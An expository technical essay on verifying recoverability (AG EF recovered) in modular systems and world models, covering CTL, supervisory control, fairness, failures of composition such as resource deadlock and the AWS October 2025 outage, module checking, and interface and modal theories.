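# Checking recoverability component by component in modular world models

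## Recoverability, components and composition

A system that moves from state to state is recoverable if, from every state it can reach, some path leads to an acceptable state. A factory cell that sometimes jams is recoverable if an operator can clear every jam, but one kind of jam that cannot be cleared makes it unrecoverable, however rare that jam is. Engineers would like to check recoverability on a model before they build, but real systems have many components, and the number of joint states soon becomes too large for any computer to handle. Checking each component by itself is not enough, because recoverable components can form a system that is not recoverable. Concurrency theorists and control engineers have worked on alternatives for some forty years.

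Recent work on AI agents uses "recoverability" and related terms in other senses. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's individual actions into five classes by the means of recovery declared for each, and *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) is about resuming or rolling back an interrupted task. In the older sense, recoverability is a property of a whole system, not of an action or a task. An agent may do something that nobody can undo, such as posting a message that people have already read, but the system stays recoverable as long as it can still reach an acceptable state. That state need not be the one it left.

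### Reading the formula

The standard mathematical picture is a transition system, which has a set of states, a set of transitions that each lead from one state to another, and one or more initial states. A path is a chain of transitions, and a state is reachable if a path leads to it from an initial state. Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian (2023), in *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control*, also label each transition with the name of an event and mark some of the states. For recoverability, the marked states are the recovered states, those that count as acceptable to return to.

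Take a machine with three states, normal, faulty and destroyed. It starts in normal, which is its only recovered state, and it has four events:

- *fail* leads from normal to faulty;
- *retry* leads from faulty back to faulty (a repair attempt that does not work);
- *repair* leads from faulty to normal;
- *wreck* leads from faulty to destroyed, and nothing leads out of destroyed.

Computation tree logic, or CTL, is a notation for statements about futures that branch. Its operators come in pairs of letters. The first letter picks out paths: A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". The second picks out moments on the path: G means "at every state, now and later" and F means "at some state, now or later". Recoverability is the formula

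$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\ \textit{recovered}$$

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. EF *recovered* is true at a state if at least one path from there meets a recovered state. It is true at normal without any move at all, since the present counts. It is true at faulty because of *repair*, and false at destroyed. AG then requires the inner condition at every reachable state. The machine can reach destroyed by *fail* and *wreck*, so the whole formula is false, and destroyed is a blocking state: a reachable state with no path to a recovered one. Delete *wreck* and the formula becomes true. Destroyed is still in the diagram, but unreachable states do not matter.

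### Properties that sound similar

Plain safety, AG ¬*destroyed*, means that the machine never enters a bad state. Guaranteed recovery, AG AF *recovered*, means that every path from every reachable state eventually reaches a recovered state. Absence of deadlock, AG EX *true* (X stands for "in the next state"), means only that every reachable state has some move out of it. For any two of these properties, a small change to the machine can make one hold and the other fail.

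| Version of the machine | Never destroyed | Recoverable | Recovery guaranteed | No deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four events | no | no | no | no |
| Without *wreck* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Without *wreck* and *repair* | yes | no | no | yes |
| Without *wreck* and *retry* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Repair* only, starting in faulty | yes | yes | yes | no |

The machine without *wreck* and *repair* is the one to worry about. It passes a safety check because it never enters the destroyed state, and a deadlock check because it never stops moving, but after its first fault it retries forever, which is called livelock. The machine in the last row does deadlock, but this is harmless because it stops in the normal state.

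Declaring every blocking state bad reduces recoverability to safety in principle, but a safety check needs the list of bad states in advance, and finding that list is most of the work. Whether a state is blocking depends on which transitions are available later, and when there are several components, that depends on all of them.

Control engineers call recoverability *nonblocking*. The concept goes back to supervisory control, a theory that Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began to publish in 1982, in which a supervisor watches a system and disables some of its events. The first example in their 1989 paper, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, is a machine that is idle, working or down. Idle is the marked state, and marked states represent completed tasks. The machine is nonblocking because every sequence of events it can produce can be extended to one that ends in idle. Malik and colleagues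 write the property as AG EF *marked*, which is the same as the recoverability formula.

### From possible to eventual recovery

Supervisory control requires that recovery be possible rather than guaranteed, because a supervisor can only prevent moves. It can keep the machine out of states it cannot recover from, but it cannot make anyone carry out the repair.

An assumption about how the system chooses its moves closes part of the gap. Under *strong fairness*, any transition that is available infinitely often happens infinitely often. In a finite system, recoverability plus strong fairness gives eventual recovery, as van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, prove with a short argument about distances. Give each state a number, the length of its shortest path to a recovered state. Recoverability means that every reachable state has such a number. Now follow a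 run that never ends. There are finitely many states, so the run visits at least one of them infinitely often; say its number is *n*. If *n* is above zero, some transition leads from there to a state numbered *n* − 1. That transition is available infinitely often, so by fairness it happens infinitely often, and the run keeps visiting a state numbered *n* − 1 as well. Repeat the step until the number is zero, and the run is in a recovered state. (A run that ends can stop only where no transition is available, and in a recoverable system such a state is itself a recovered one.)

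Randomness can replace a fairness assumption. If every transition in a finite recoverable system has a fixed positive probability, the system recovers with probability 1, whatever those probabilities are.

The argument requires a finite state space. Suppose each failed *retry* adds one to a wear counter with no upper limit, and *repair* stays available. A run that retries forever never visits the same state twice, so no single transition is available more than once, and strong fairness does not rule out the run.

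Strong fairness is also a more demanding assumption than it looks. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in turn but is not strongly fair. Customers at the third window might always arrive just after the clerk has started on the first and leave just before the clerk has finished with the second, so they wait infinitely often and are never served. A scheduler that is strongly fair to *n* windows needs at least *n*! memory states, while *n* are enough for a weaker kind of fairness. Eventual recovery is therefore a separate claim, and it needs its own argument about whoever or whatever picks the moves. No sensible fairness assumption helps once a system is in a blocking state.

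### Composition

A component is a part of the model with its own states and its own list of events. An event on only one component's list is *local*, and only that component moves when it happens. An event on several lists is *shared*. It happens only when every component that lists it is in a state that allows it, and then all of those components move at once. The composition is the resulting joint system. Each joint state consists of one state per component and counts as recovered only if every component is in a recovered state.

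The machine without *wreck* can be combined with a technician who is either free or away, with free as the technician's recovered state. *Leave* and *return* are local to the technician, and *fail* and *retry* are local to the machine. The two components share *repair*, which the technician can take only when free. Four joint states are reachable, and the recovered one is (normal, free). In (faulty, away), the machine alone could take *repair*, but the pair cannot, so it recovers by *return* and then *repair*. The other two unrecovered states each need only one event to recover, so the pair is recoverable.

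Recovery is still not guaranteed, and adding the technician makes it slightly harder to guarantee. In one possible run, the machine keeps retrying while the technician comes and goes without ever doing the repair. *Repair* is available again and again, but never continuously. Weak fairness permits this run because it covers only events that stay available, so strong fairness is needed to exclude it. Such interruptions are normal among components, since a shared event can occur only when every component that shares it is ready.

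*Hiding* replaces the name of a local event with a silent one, usually written τ. The move remains in the component, but no other component can synchronise with it. *Leave* and *return* can be hidden from the start. *Repair* becomes local, and so can be hidden, only once the machine and technician are composed, and only if no third component lists it. Silent moves often allow states to merge, and the compositional algorithms that simplify a system in steps depend heavily on hiding.

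They are needed because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Two components with three states each can have nine joint states, and *n* components with *N* states each can have up to $N^n$. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, give the example of ten machines with five states each, which can have about 10 million joint states. Malik and colleagues put the limit for programs that store every state separately at about 100 million states on a standard PC, and twelve such machines can exceed that. Data structures that represent whole sets of states at once have handled $10^{20}$ states, but 29 machines can exceed that too. These joint-state counts for the machines are upper limits, since shared events often make many combinations unreachable. Even so, any algorithm is likely to take exponential time in the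 worst case, and the hope is to do much better on the systems that engineers encounter in practice.

Composing a component with others can only remove moves that it could make alone. This makes safety easier to check, because if one component rules out a bad event, the whole system does too. But other components can also remove the moves needed to recover, so a recoverability claim about one component has to mention its *environment*, meaning everything it interacts with, including the other components. An *assumption* is a condition on that environment, for instance that an absent technician can always return. A *guarantee* is a condition that the component itself provides, for instance that it never refuses a repair when faulty. An *assume-guarantee contract* states that the component provides its guarantee whenever its environment meets the assumption.

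### World models and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, at best a proof that anyone can check, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. "Safety" here covers any important requirement on behaviour, so AG EF *recovered* could serve as a specification even though it is not a safety property in the narrow sense. The paper recommends that the model cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, err towards including too many. For "never destroyed", extra behaviour in the model causes at worst a false alarm, but the advice needs care for recoverability,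 because an extra transition may be a way back that the real world does not have.

Large world models will probably be modular, partly because nobody could write or check one in a single piece. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining approximate models as modules of one another, much as science models a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Their world model for a self-driving car has separate models of the rest of the vehicle, other road users, road and weather, and human preferences. Some of these are learned from data and others are written by experts. They also expect the verifier to split its proof into obligations on individual components, but acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification to verify them against. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and similar systems, also recommends working component by component and calls end-to-end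 verification computationally intractable. The British research agency ARIA plans to use modular models too, in a programme Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

None of this is enough to check a modular world model for recoverability one module at a time. That takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to identify the couplings that destroy recoverability, because they determine what a component must be able to assume about its surroundings. Those assumptions determine which details a simplified description of the component must keep. Stepwise checks and contract proofs both require this description. Continuous and random dynamics need further tools. Together, these requirements determine what a modular world model would have to expose.

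## How components that recover can form a system that does not

For example, two machines, A and B, might share two resources, r1 and r2, such as a crane and a test rig. Machine A starts in its normal state (A0). When it fails (A1), it needs both resources for its repair. It takes r1 first (A2) and then r2 (A3), and when the repair is done it releases both and returns to A0. Machine B works the same way, except that it takes r2 first (B2) and then r1 (B3). A machine counts as recovered when it is in its normal state.

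Each machine on its own moves through its states in a single loop, so it can always return to normal. The resources are also components. Their recovered state is *free*, and each returns to it when its holder releases it. A and r2 share the event "A takes r2", which can occur only when r2 is free. The machines' states determine which resources are free, so 16 pairs of machine states describe the whole system.

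| | B0 normal | B1 failed | B2 holds r2 | B3 holds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0 normal** | recovered | can recover | can recover | can recover |
| **A1 failed** | can recover | can recover | can recover | can recover |
| **A2 holds r1** | can recover | can recover | blocking | impossible |
| **A3 holds both** | can recover | can recover | impossible | impossible |

Three pairs are impossible because both machines would hold the same resource. The system can reach the other 13, and in 12 of these at most one machine holds a resource. That machine can take whatever it still needs, finish its repair and release both resources, after which the other machine can do the same. The exception is (A2, B2), which the system reaches if both machines fail, A takes r1 and B takes r2. A then needs r2, B needs r1, and no event is possible. Neither machine's own diagram shows this, because A2 and B2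 each have an outgoing transition there.

A deadlock check would also find this state, but only because the example contains nothing else. If the example also included a clock that ticks by itself, every joint state would have a move out of it, and the deadlock check would pass even though the machines were still stuck.

### Two ways to repair it

One fix is to make both machines take r1 first. B2 now means that B holds r1, so four pairs are impossible (A2 or A3 together with B2 or B3) and 12 remain. The system can recover from all 12, because only the machine that holds r1 can take r2, so r2 is always free when that machine needs it. A rank function would prove the same thing without a list of states. It assigns each state a number that some available move lowers until the system has recovered.

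Programmers call this repair lock ordering. It adds no overhead at run time, but it is a convention that every user of the resources has to follow. If another supplier later adds a third machine that takes r2 first, the jam can come back even though nobody has changed A or B.

The other repair keeps the original order and adds a timeout. A machine that holds one resource may give up, release it and return to its failed state. All 13 states can now recover. From (A2, B2), for example, A can release r1, B can take it and finish, and A can then start again. But the system can also repeat the same cycle forever, in which A takes r1, B takes r2, A gives up, and then B gives up. In each round A has a brief chance to take r2 and B has a brief chance to take r1, so only strong fairness or some randomness in the waiting times excludes this run, as with the machine and its technician.

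The timeout also depends on events happening one at a time. Suppose the two machines have identical clocks, always take their first resource at the same instant, and always give up at the same instant. After both have failed, the system alternates between (A1, B1) and (A2, B2) and cannot recover. A model that lets one machine act before the other would still contain the path back, so it would wrongly imply that the system can recover.

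### Two plants that start each other

Machines can also block each other without holding anything. Suppose two plants, P and Q, are each either running or down. Either can trip at any time, but P can restart only while Q is running, and Q only while P is running. If one plant is down, the system can recover because the other is still running. But if the second plant trips before the first has restarted, neither can ever restart.

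Ordering and timeouts do not help here because there are no resources to acquire in order or release. A supervisor cannot help either if no one can prevent a plant from tripping. The system needs a new action, such as a way for one of the plants to start on its own. Many power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so grid operators keep some generators that can start without it.

Each plant satisfies a reasonable contract, which is that it restarts whenever the other is running. Both contracts still hold when both plants are down, because neither assumption is met. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, describe the same gap in computer systems as a bootstrap problem. They begin with components that each settle into a good state if their surroundings behave well. As a sanity check on a combination, they require that each component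 can settle once the components acting on it have settled. The two plants pass this check, but a large enough shock can leave every component unsettled, and then none has the settled neighbours it needs.

### Why safety carries over and recoverability does not

In both examples, composition took away moves a component needed. A could take r2 in its own diagram, but not while B held it. Local properties often fail to hold globally, which *Compositional model checking* (Clarke, Long and McMillan, 1989) identifies as the main difficulty with checking components separately.

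Some properties do carry over from a component to the whole system, and Grumberg and Long (1994) identify a large class of them in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*. A *universal* formula makes claims only about all paths. It can contain the path operator A but not E, and "not" may appear only directly in front of a basic statement, because "not on all paths" means "on some path", which is what E expresses. They prove that if a component satisfies a universal formula, so does every system that contains the component.

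The proof takes any path of the whole system and deletes everything except the component's own part. The component could have taken the remaining path alone, because composition never adds moves. The formula is true of all the component's paths, so it is true of this one. In Grumberg and Long's model, every component moves at every step. With local events, a component may stand still while others move, but the proof still works for "never destroyed" because a component that stands still does not enter a new state.

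Recoverability, AG EF *recovered*, is outside the class because it contains an E. Grumberg and Long use "it is always possible to reach *p*" as their example of such a formula. The AG part alone would carry over from a component to the system, but the path that EF requires may use events that other components do not allow.

Proving a stronger property, guaranteed recovery (AG AF *recovered*), for each component does not rule out a deadlock in the composed system. The formula has no E in it, so the theorem seems to cover it, but Grumberg and Long count only infinite paths. No infinite path passes through a deadlock such as (A2, B2), so a universal formula can be true of a system that gets stuck there. The usual remedy, which Malik and colleagues mention, is to count finite paths that end in a deadlock as well. Guaranteed recovery then no longer carries over from the components to the system,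 because composition can create deadlocks that no component had.

To prove that a system is safe, it is enough to find a group of its components that is already safe. Malik and colleagues report that tools often succeed with a small part of the system, using failed attempts to decide which component to add next. Recoverability can't be proved this way, because even if nine components out of ten are proved recoverable together, the tenth may block a step that the others need to recover.

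Composition can also destroy recoverability without blocking any moves. For example, suppose two pumps take turns, so that at every *swap* the one on duty goes idle and the idle one goes on duty. If idle is the recovered state for both, each pump always returns to it, but the pair never recovers because the pumps are never idle together. The problem here is probably the choice of recovered states, and whoever writes the specification should ask whether all the components need to be idle at the same time.

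### Components that recover only in company

Removing moves can also make a system recoverable. The machine that *wreck* takes from faulty to destroyed is not recoverable by itself. Suppose that *wreck* requires someone to switch the power back on while the machine is faulty, and that an interlock prevents this. In the model, the interlock lists *wreck* among its events but has no state that allows it. The pair can therefore never reach the destroyed state, so it is recoverable even though the machine alone is not. If the interlock did not list *wreck*, the event would be local to the machine and could still occur.

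Having only recoverable components is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be recoverable. A tool that accepted every combination of trap-free components would wrongly accept the two-resource example, and one that rejected every component with a trap would reject many recoverable systems.

Supervisors work by disabling events, so they rely on the helpful effect but can also cause the harmful one. Engineers often compute a separate supervisor for each requirement because this is easier than computing one for all of them. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains that each of these supervisors is nonblocking, but together they can block, since each may disable events that another needs. Engineers then have to check for conflicts, and if they find one, they can compute a coordinator that disables further events to prevent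 blocking.

Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, calls the problem of deciding whether a composition of nonblocking components is itself nonblocking the "modular nonblockingness problem". The paper reports that no polynomial-time algorithm for it was known at the time.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business AWS had an outage of more than fourteen hours in its Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began with software meant to keep DynamoDB running. Many other AWS services depend on this database, and other computers find it through a network address record. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for this record, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run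 independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails.

An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, applies it, and then deletes plans that are much older. On the night of the outage, one Enactor made this check but was then unusually slow to apply its plan. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own old one. The second Enactor was just starting its clean-up and deleted the old plan because of its age, although that plan was now in force. This left the address record empty, so DynamoDB could not be reached through it.

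An Enactor on its own would have replaced a bad plan with the next one. But the deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying any further plan. Operators had to repair the record by hand, and restored it after a little over two and a half hours. The state is blocking if the model includes only the automation, but recoverable if it also counts the operators as a component.

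*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) reproduces the accident in a small model written in TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can search their states. In the first version, each Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted action, and nothing went wrong. The fault appeared when Demirbas split this action into three steps, so that one Enactor could act between the steps of another. This version violates the safety property that no Enactor ever deletes the active plan. The model does not explain why the system stayed down, because its *apply* step lets a newer plan replace the deleted one, and the real system could not recover that way.

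AWS built its own TLA+ model after the outage. According to an AWS talk reported in the Surfing Complexity blog post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), later, incremental changes introduced this fault, which the original design did not have. A check at design time would have passed, so this kind of check has to be repeated whenever a component changes.

Repairing DynamoDB did not end the outage. Another program, the DropletWorkflow Manager, keeps a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines, and AWS cannot start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring throughout the night. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Renewing a lease and retrying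 after a timeout were each routine, but together they kept the manager too busy to make progress. It was stuck for almost two hours, until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, which emptied their queues. An hour and a quarter later, every server had a lease again.

This second failure is more like the endless retrying in the two-resource example than the jam. It would count as recoverable in a model without clocks or queue lengths, since the model would contain a path on which each renewal finishes in time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases, in which a system stays overloaded after the cause of the overload has gone. In one of its simulations, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up on a request after 5 seconds and try again, up to five times. After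 a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server recovers if its queue holds at most 35 requests, but stays overloaded if it holds 150. The likely reason is that a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, so clients have given up on each request by the time the server reaches it, whereas a full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds.

Isaacs and colleagues also define such systems mathematically, as having separate groups of states that can each be reached from the others, but only after a very long time on average. A system can therefore satisfy AG EF *recovered* and still stay down for longer than anyone is willing to wait. Ruling this out requires a model that includes times and probabilities.

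### Where to look first

Four kinds of coupling are worth looking for before any full check, because the search is quick and they account for most of the cases above. Some conflicts involve none of them, as with the two pumps.

- **Shared resources.** For each component, list the resources that it holds while it waits for others. If one component can hold r1 and wait for r2 while another holds r2 and waits for r1, they can jam, and so can a longer circle of components. A common order removes the circle.

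- **Circular start-up needs.** Draw an arrow from each component to whatever must be running before it can restart. A circle of arrows means that the components in it may be unable to restart once all of them are down. The restart procedure is the place to look, because a dependency that matters only after a total shutdown never appears in normal operation.

- **Feedback.** Draw an arrow from one component to another if the first can push the second away from its good states, or fail to bring it closer when it should. For components that pass their sanity check, Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that without a circle of such arrows the components cannot keep one another unsettled forever. A circle is only a warning, since the order of events decides whether it does any harm. On a large gaming platform that they studied, overloaded servers failed to report to a manager, which took them for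 dead, put them to sleep and woke others. Waking took longer than going to sleep, so the remaining servers were overloaded too, and the number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the servers that had originally crashed were available again. The redesigned manager delays each *sleep* command until the replacements are awake. Some circles run through things that no interface mentions, such as the temperature of a room.

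- **Common repair capacity.** Components that never interact in normal operation may need the same technicians, spare parts or tools when they fail. Two technicians are enough for two broken machines that need both of them, provided they go to one machine together. If each goes to a different machine and waits there for the other, the two-resource jam is back. The repair tools may also depend on the system that they are meant to repair. During the AWS outage, engineers had to get some internal tools working again before they could continue with the recovery.

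## What a component may assume about its surroundings

"Machine B recovers" is an incomplete claim. In the two-resource example it is true of B alone, but false of B next to a machine that takes the resources in the opposite order. There are four ways to complete it:

- B recovers *alone*, when no other component can refuse it an event.
- B recovers *in every environment*, whatever the other components refuse.
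- B recovers *in some environment*, so at least one system could use it.
- B recovers *in every environment that meets a stated assumption*.

Four small machines show how these assumptions differ. Each starts in its normal state, which is its only recovered state, and each can fail without its surroundings being able to prevent it. Whether a machine has recovered depends only on its own state.

| Machine | Alone | Every environment | Some environment | Sufficient assumption |
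|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a technician for repair | yes | no | yes | a technician can always come |
| Repairs itself | yes | yes | yes | none needed |
| Needs a technician, and breaks for good if someone switches it on while faulty | no | no | yes | a technician can always come, and nobody switches it on while faulty |
| Can break for good by itself | no | no | no | none would help |

Requiring a component to recover when it runs by itself is too weak, since both machines in the two-resource example do so and still jam when combined. Requiring it to recover in every environment is usually too strong, because any component that needs a technician, a spare part or a free resource will fail in an environment that does not provide it. A component must recover in at least one environment to be of any use, but this is only a minimum. The remaining option is to require recovery under an assumption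 about the environment, and most of the difficulty is in choosing and checking that assumption.

### Customers who only withdraw

*Robust Satisfaction* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) illustrates the problem with a cash machine that has four states. The machine starts in *wait*. When a customer comes, it moves to *read*, where it reads what the customer wants. It then moves to *get* to receive a deposit or to *give* to pay out a withdrawal, and returns to *wait* afterward.

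In CTL, the recoverability formula with *get* as the recovered state is AG EF *get*, which means that the machine can always get money eventually. A standard model checker finds a path to *get* from each of the four states, so the formula holds in the model. But if all the customers only withdraw, the machine cycles through *wait*, *read* and *give* forever, and no path leads to *get*.

The diagram does not record who makes each choice. *Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) compares two drinks machines with identical diagrams. One chooses between coffee and tea by itself, and the other asks the customer. The first can always go on to serve tea, but the second never will if every customer orders coffee. Model checkers of the time treated both as *closed* systems, which make all their own choices, and so reported that both can always go on to serve tea.

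The paper's remedy is *module checking*. It divides a component's states into system states, where the component chooses the next move, and environment states, where the environment does. At an environment state, the environment may disable some of the moves but must leave at least one, and it can disable different moves on each visit. The component passes if the formula holds whatever moves the environment disables.

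For AG EF *get*, this does not require trying every environment. Call a state *safe* if no environment can rule out reaching *get* from there. A program can find the safe states step by step:

1. Mark *get* as safe.
2. Mark a system state as safe if at least one of its successors is safe.
3. Mark an environment state as safe if all its successors are safe.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes.

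The formula holds in every environment if and only if all reachable states are safe. In the cash machine, *read* is an environment state that leads to *get* and *give*, so it becomes safe only once *give* is safe. *Give* becomes safe only after *wait* does, and *wait* only after *read* does. None of the three ever becomes safe, so the machine fails the check.

### What the check costs

Module checking for arbitrary CTL formulas is EXPTIME-complete, which means that every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case. The exponential growth comes from the length of the formula. For any fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the component.

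Recoverability is much easier to check. Kupferman and Vardi use the name "always possibly" for properties of the form AG EF *p*, where *p* is a condition on single states, and prove that module checking them takes linear time. In the journal version, *Module checking* (2001), Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper therefore conclude that existing tools need only a small adjustment to handle these properties.

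The bound is linear in the number of states, but a component made of many smaller ones can have exponentially many joint states. Ordinary model checking of a CTL formula can still use memory that grows only polynomially with the sizes of the smaller components. Most complexity theorists would not expect the same saving for module checking of "always possibly" properties, because that problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

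The environment may also be unable to observe some of the component's variables. *Module Checking Revisited* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1997) covers this case. An environment must behave the same way in situations it cannot distinguish, so fewer environments are possible and the component passes more easily. But the check is harder because it has to track which situations look the same from outside. For CTL in general, the time can then grow exponentially with the size of the component as well as with the length of the formula.

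### Recoverability as a mixed formula

A universal formula that holds for a component also holds for any system that contains it, so none of this affects universal formulas. AG EF *recovered* combines a universal part, AG, with an existential part, EF. An environment can make it false by removing a way back, as the customers do, or make it true by removing the way into a state from which recovery is impossible, as an interlock does. Recoverability is therefore what Kupferman and Vardi call a *mixed* formula, meaning that neither it nor its negation is universal.

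Whether a mixed formula holds can also depend on environments that do more than disable moves. In *Robust Satisfaction*, the environment is another component with its own hidden state, and it may be *nondeterministic*, meaning it can react to the same events in different ways. A component *robustly satisfies* a formula if the formula holds in the component's composition with every such environment.

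The cash machine shows the difference. Consider the claim that either the machine can get money next from every successor of *wait*, or it can give money next from every successor of *wait*:

$$\mathbf{AX}\,\mathbf{EX}\ \textit{get}\ \lor\ \mathbf{AX}\,\mathbf{EX}\ \textit{give}$$

An environment that only disables moves cannot make this claim false, because the move from *wait* leads to *read*, and at least one of the two moves from *read* has to remain. But suppose the next customer may be either a depositor or a withdrawer, and that this is settled on arrival. The joint system then has two versions of *read*, one that only *get* can follow and another that only *give* can follow, so both halves of the claim are false.

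Kupferman and Vardi prove that formulas that are not mixed never need this extra check. Their theorem does not cover recoverability, but a short argument shows that recoverability does not need the check either. An environment refutes AG EF *recovered* if it allows even one run to a state from which recovery is impossible. Suppose a nondeterministic environment allows such a run. If we fix its choices along that run and fix its other choices arbitrarily, the run is still possible. Recovery from its last state is still impossible, because fixing choices only removes paths. The resulting deterministic environment therefore also refutes the formula.

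Game theory covers the separate question of how a component should choose its moves against an opponent who reacts to them.

### Prohibitions are not enough

*Module Checking Revisited* also adds assumptions, using the example of a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches on request. The machine cannot always eventually serve cheese if everyone in the queue wants ham, but it can in a vegetarian village. Checking a guarantee under an assumption is the same as module checking the single formula "assumption implies guarantee".

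The assumption "nobody orders ham" is a prohibition. It helps here only because the environment must always leave at least one move, so somebody has to order cheese. If the villagers can also stop buying sandwiches, the machine might never serve cheese again, even if nobody orders ham.

In many systems, including the two-resource example, the other components can refuse every shared event, and an environment that refuses everything satisfies every prohibition. An assumption that supports recovery must therefore state that something remains available, for example that a customer who wants cheese can always come. Prohibitions are still useful for keeping a component out of states it could not recover from.

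Assumptions also make the check require more computation. "Assumption implies AG EF *recovered*" is not an "always possibly" property, so the linear-time method does not apply to it directly, and the general exponential bound applies instead. Interface theories avoid this by restricting what an assumption can express. The designer writes the assumption as a state diagram, and a program compares diagrams move by move.

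### Interface automata

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced *interface automata* in 2001. An interface automaton is a state diagram in which each event is an input, an output or an internal move. A component does not have to accept every input in every state. When the designer leaves an input out of a state, they are assuming that the environment will not send it in that state.

For example, a sender accepts a message from a client and transmits it over a network. If the transmission fails, it tries once more, and if that fails too, it outputs *fail*. The client accepts *ok* but has no way to handle *fail*. A program composes the two as follows:

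1. It builds the joint diagram and marks the *illegal* states, in which one component can produce an output that the other does not accept. Here this is the state after two failed transmissions.
2. It also marks every state from which outputs and internal moves alone can lead to an illegal state, since no environment could prevent that.
3. It removes the inputs that lead to marked states. Here it removes the second failure report from the network.

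If the initial state is unmarked, the two components are *compatible*. This definition is optimistic because it requires only that some environment can keep the components out of illegal states. The composed interface also records what such an environment must avoid. For example, the sender and client may be used only with a network that never fails twice in a row.

*Richer Interface Automata* contrasts optimistic theories with pessimistic ones, which define composition only for a restricted set of components. An optimistic theory suits a designer who can still choose the rest of the system, while a pessimistic one suits a supplier who has no control over it.

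For recovery, both the assumptions and the rule for replacing components are too weak. The assumption about the network only forbids certain behavior, so a network that never answers also meets it, and the sender then waits forever. One interface automaton *refines* another, and may replace it, if it accepts at least as many inputs and produces no additional outputs. Because it may produce fewer outputs, a repair service that never reports *done* can replace one that does, and a machine waiting for that report will then never restart.

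### May and must moves

A theory of recovery needs a way to require that a move be available. *Modal transition systems*, which Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced in 1988, have two kinds of move: *may* moves, which the component might make, and *must* moves, which every correct implementation makes available. Every must move is also a may move. In an interface for a repairable machine, *fail* could be a may move and *repair* a must move. A supplier could then deliver a machine that never fails, but not one that fails and then cannot be repaired.

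*Modal Interfaces* (Raclet, Badouel and colleagues, 2009) combines these two kinds of move with the inputs and outputs of interface automata. The theory has four main operations.

*Refinement* adds detail to an interface. It can drop any may move that is not also a must move, or turn it into a must move. An implementation is a fully refined interface, in which every remaining move is definitely available.

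*Conjunction* combines two descriptions of the same component. A move is allowed only if both allow it, and required if either requires it. Suppose the safety team forbids a restart while a door is open and the maintenance team requires one. The two descriptions then contradict each other in that state, so a program removes it, along with any state that has a required move into it.

*Composition* joins different components. A shared event is a may move of the whole if it is a may move of every component that lists it, and a must move of the whole only if it is a must move of all of them. Raclet and colleagues prove that the composed implementation is correct for the composed interface if each implementation is correct for its own, so suppliers can work independently.

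Given interfaces for the whole system and for an existing component, *quotient* describes every component that could correctly complete the system. If the system requires *repair* in some state and the existing machine has it as a must move, the missing technician must offer it too. If the machine has it only as a may move, no technician can make up for this, and the program has to keep the system out of that state. Quotients also connect interfaces to assume-guarantee contracts, because dividing the guarantee by the assumption gives the interface that the component has to implement.

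If the environment could cause an error, known as an illegal state, the composed interface moves to a special state after which any behavior is allowed. The suppliers then have no further obligations, so none of them has guaranteed recovery.

### The check for recovery

Recoverability covers every reachable state, so a check has to consider everything that an implementation might do, which means all may moves. It also requires a way back, and this has to exist in every implementation, so it can use only must moves. The condition is

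$$\mathbf{AG}_{\text{may}}\ \mathbf{EF}_{\text{must}}\ \textit{recovered}$$

In words, from every state that may moves can reach, a path of must moves leads to a recovered state.

The check gives wrong answers if it uses the same kind of move for reachability and for the way back. If the way back could use may moves, an interface with an optional *repair* would pass, even though a supplier could leave the repair out. If only must moves counted towards reachability, the check would ignore an optional *fail* and never look for a way back from it.

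The same condition follows from a logic for incomplete models, which Godefroid applies to open systems in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* (2003). In this logic, a claim about all next states is true only if it holds after every may move, and a claim about some next state is true only if it holds after at least one must move. Godefroid represents the component's own moves as must moves and the environment's as may moves. Unlike Kupferman and Vardi, Godefroid also lets the environment refuse every move.

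If an interface passes the check, all its implementations are recoverable, provided that an implementation is in a recovered state whenever its interface is. This is because every state the implementation can reach corresponds to one the interface can reach by may moves. The interface has a path of must moves from that state to a recovered state, and the implementation has to have the same path.

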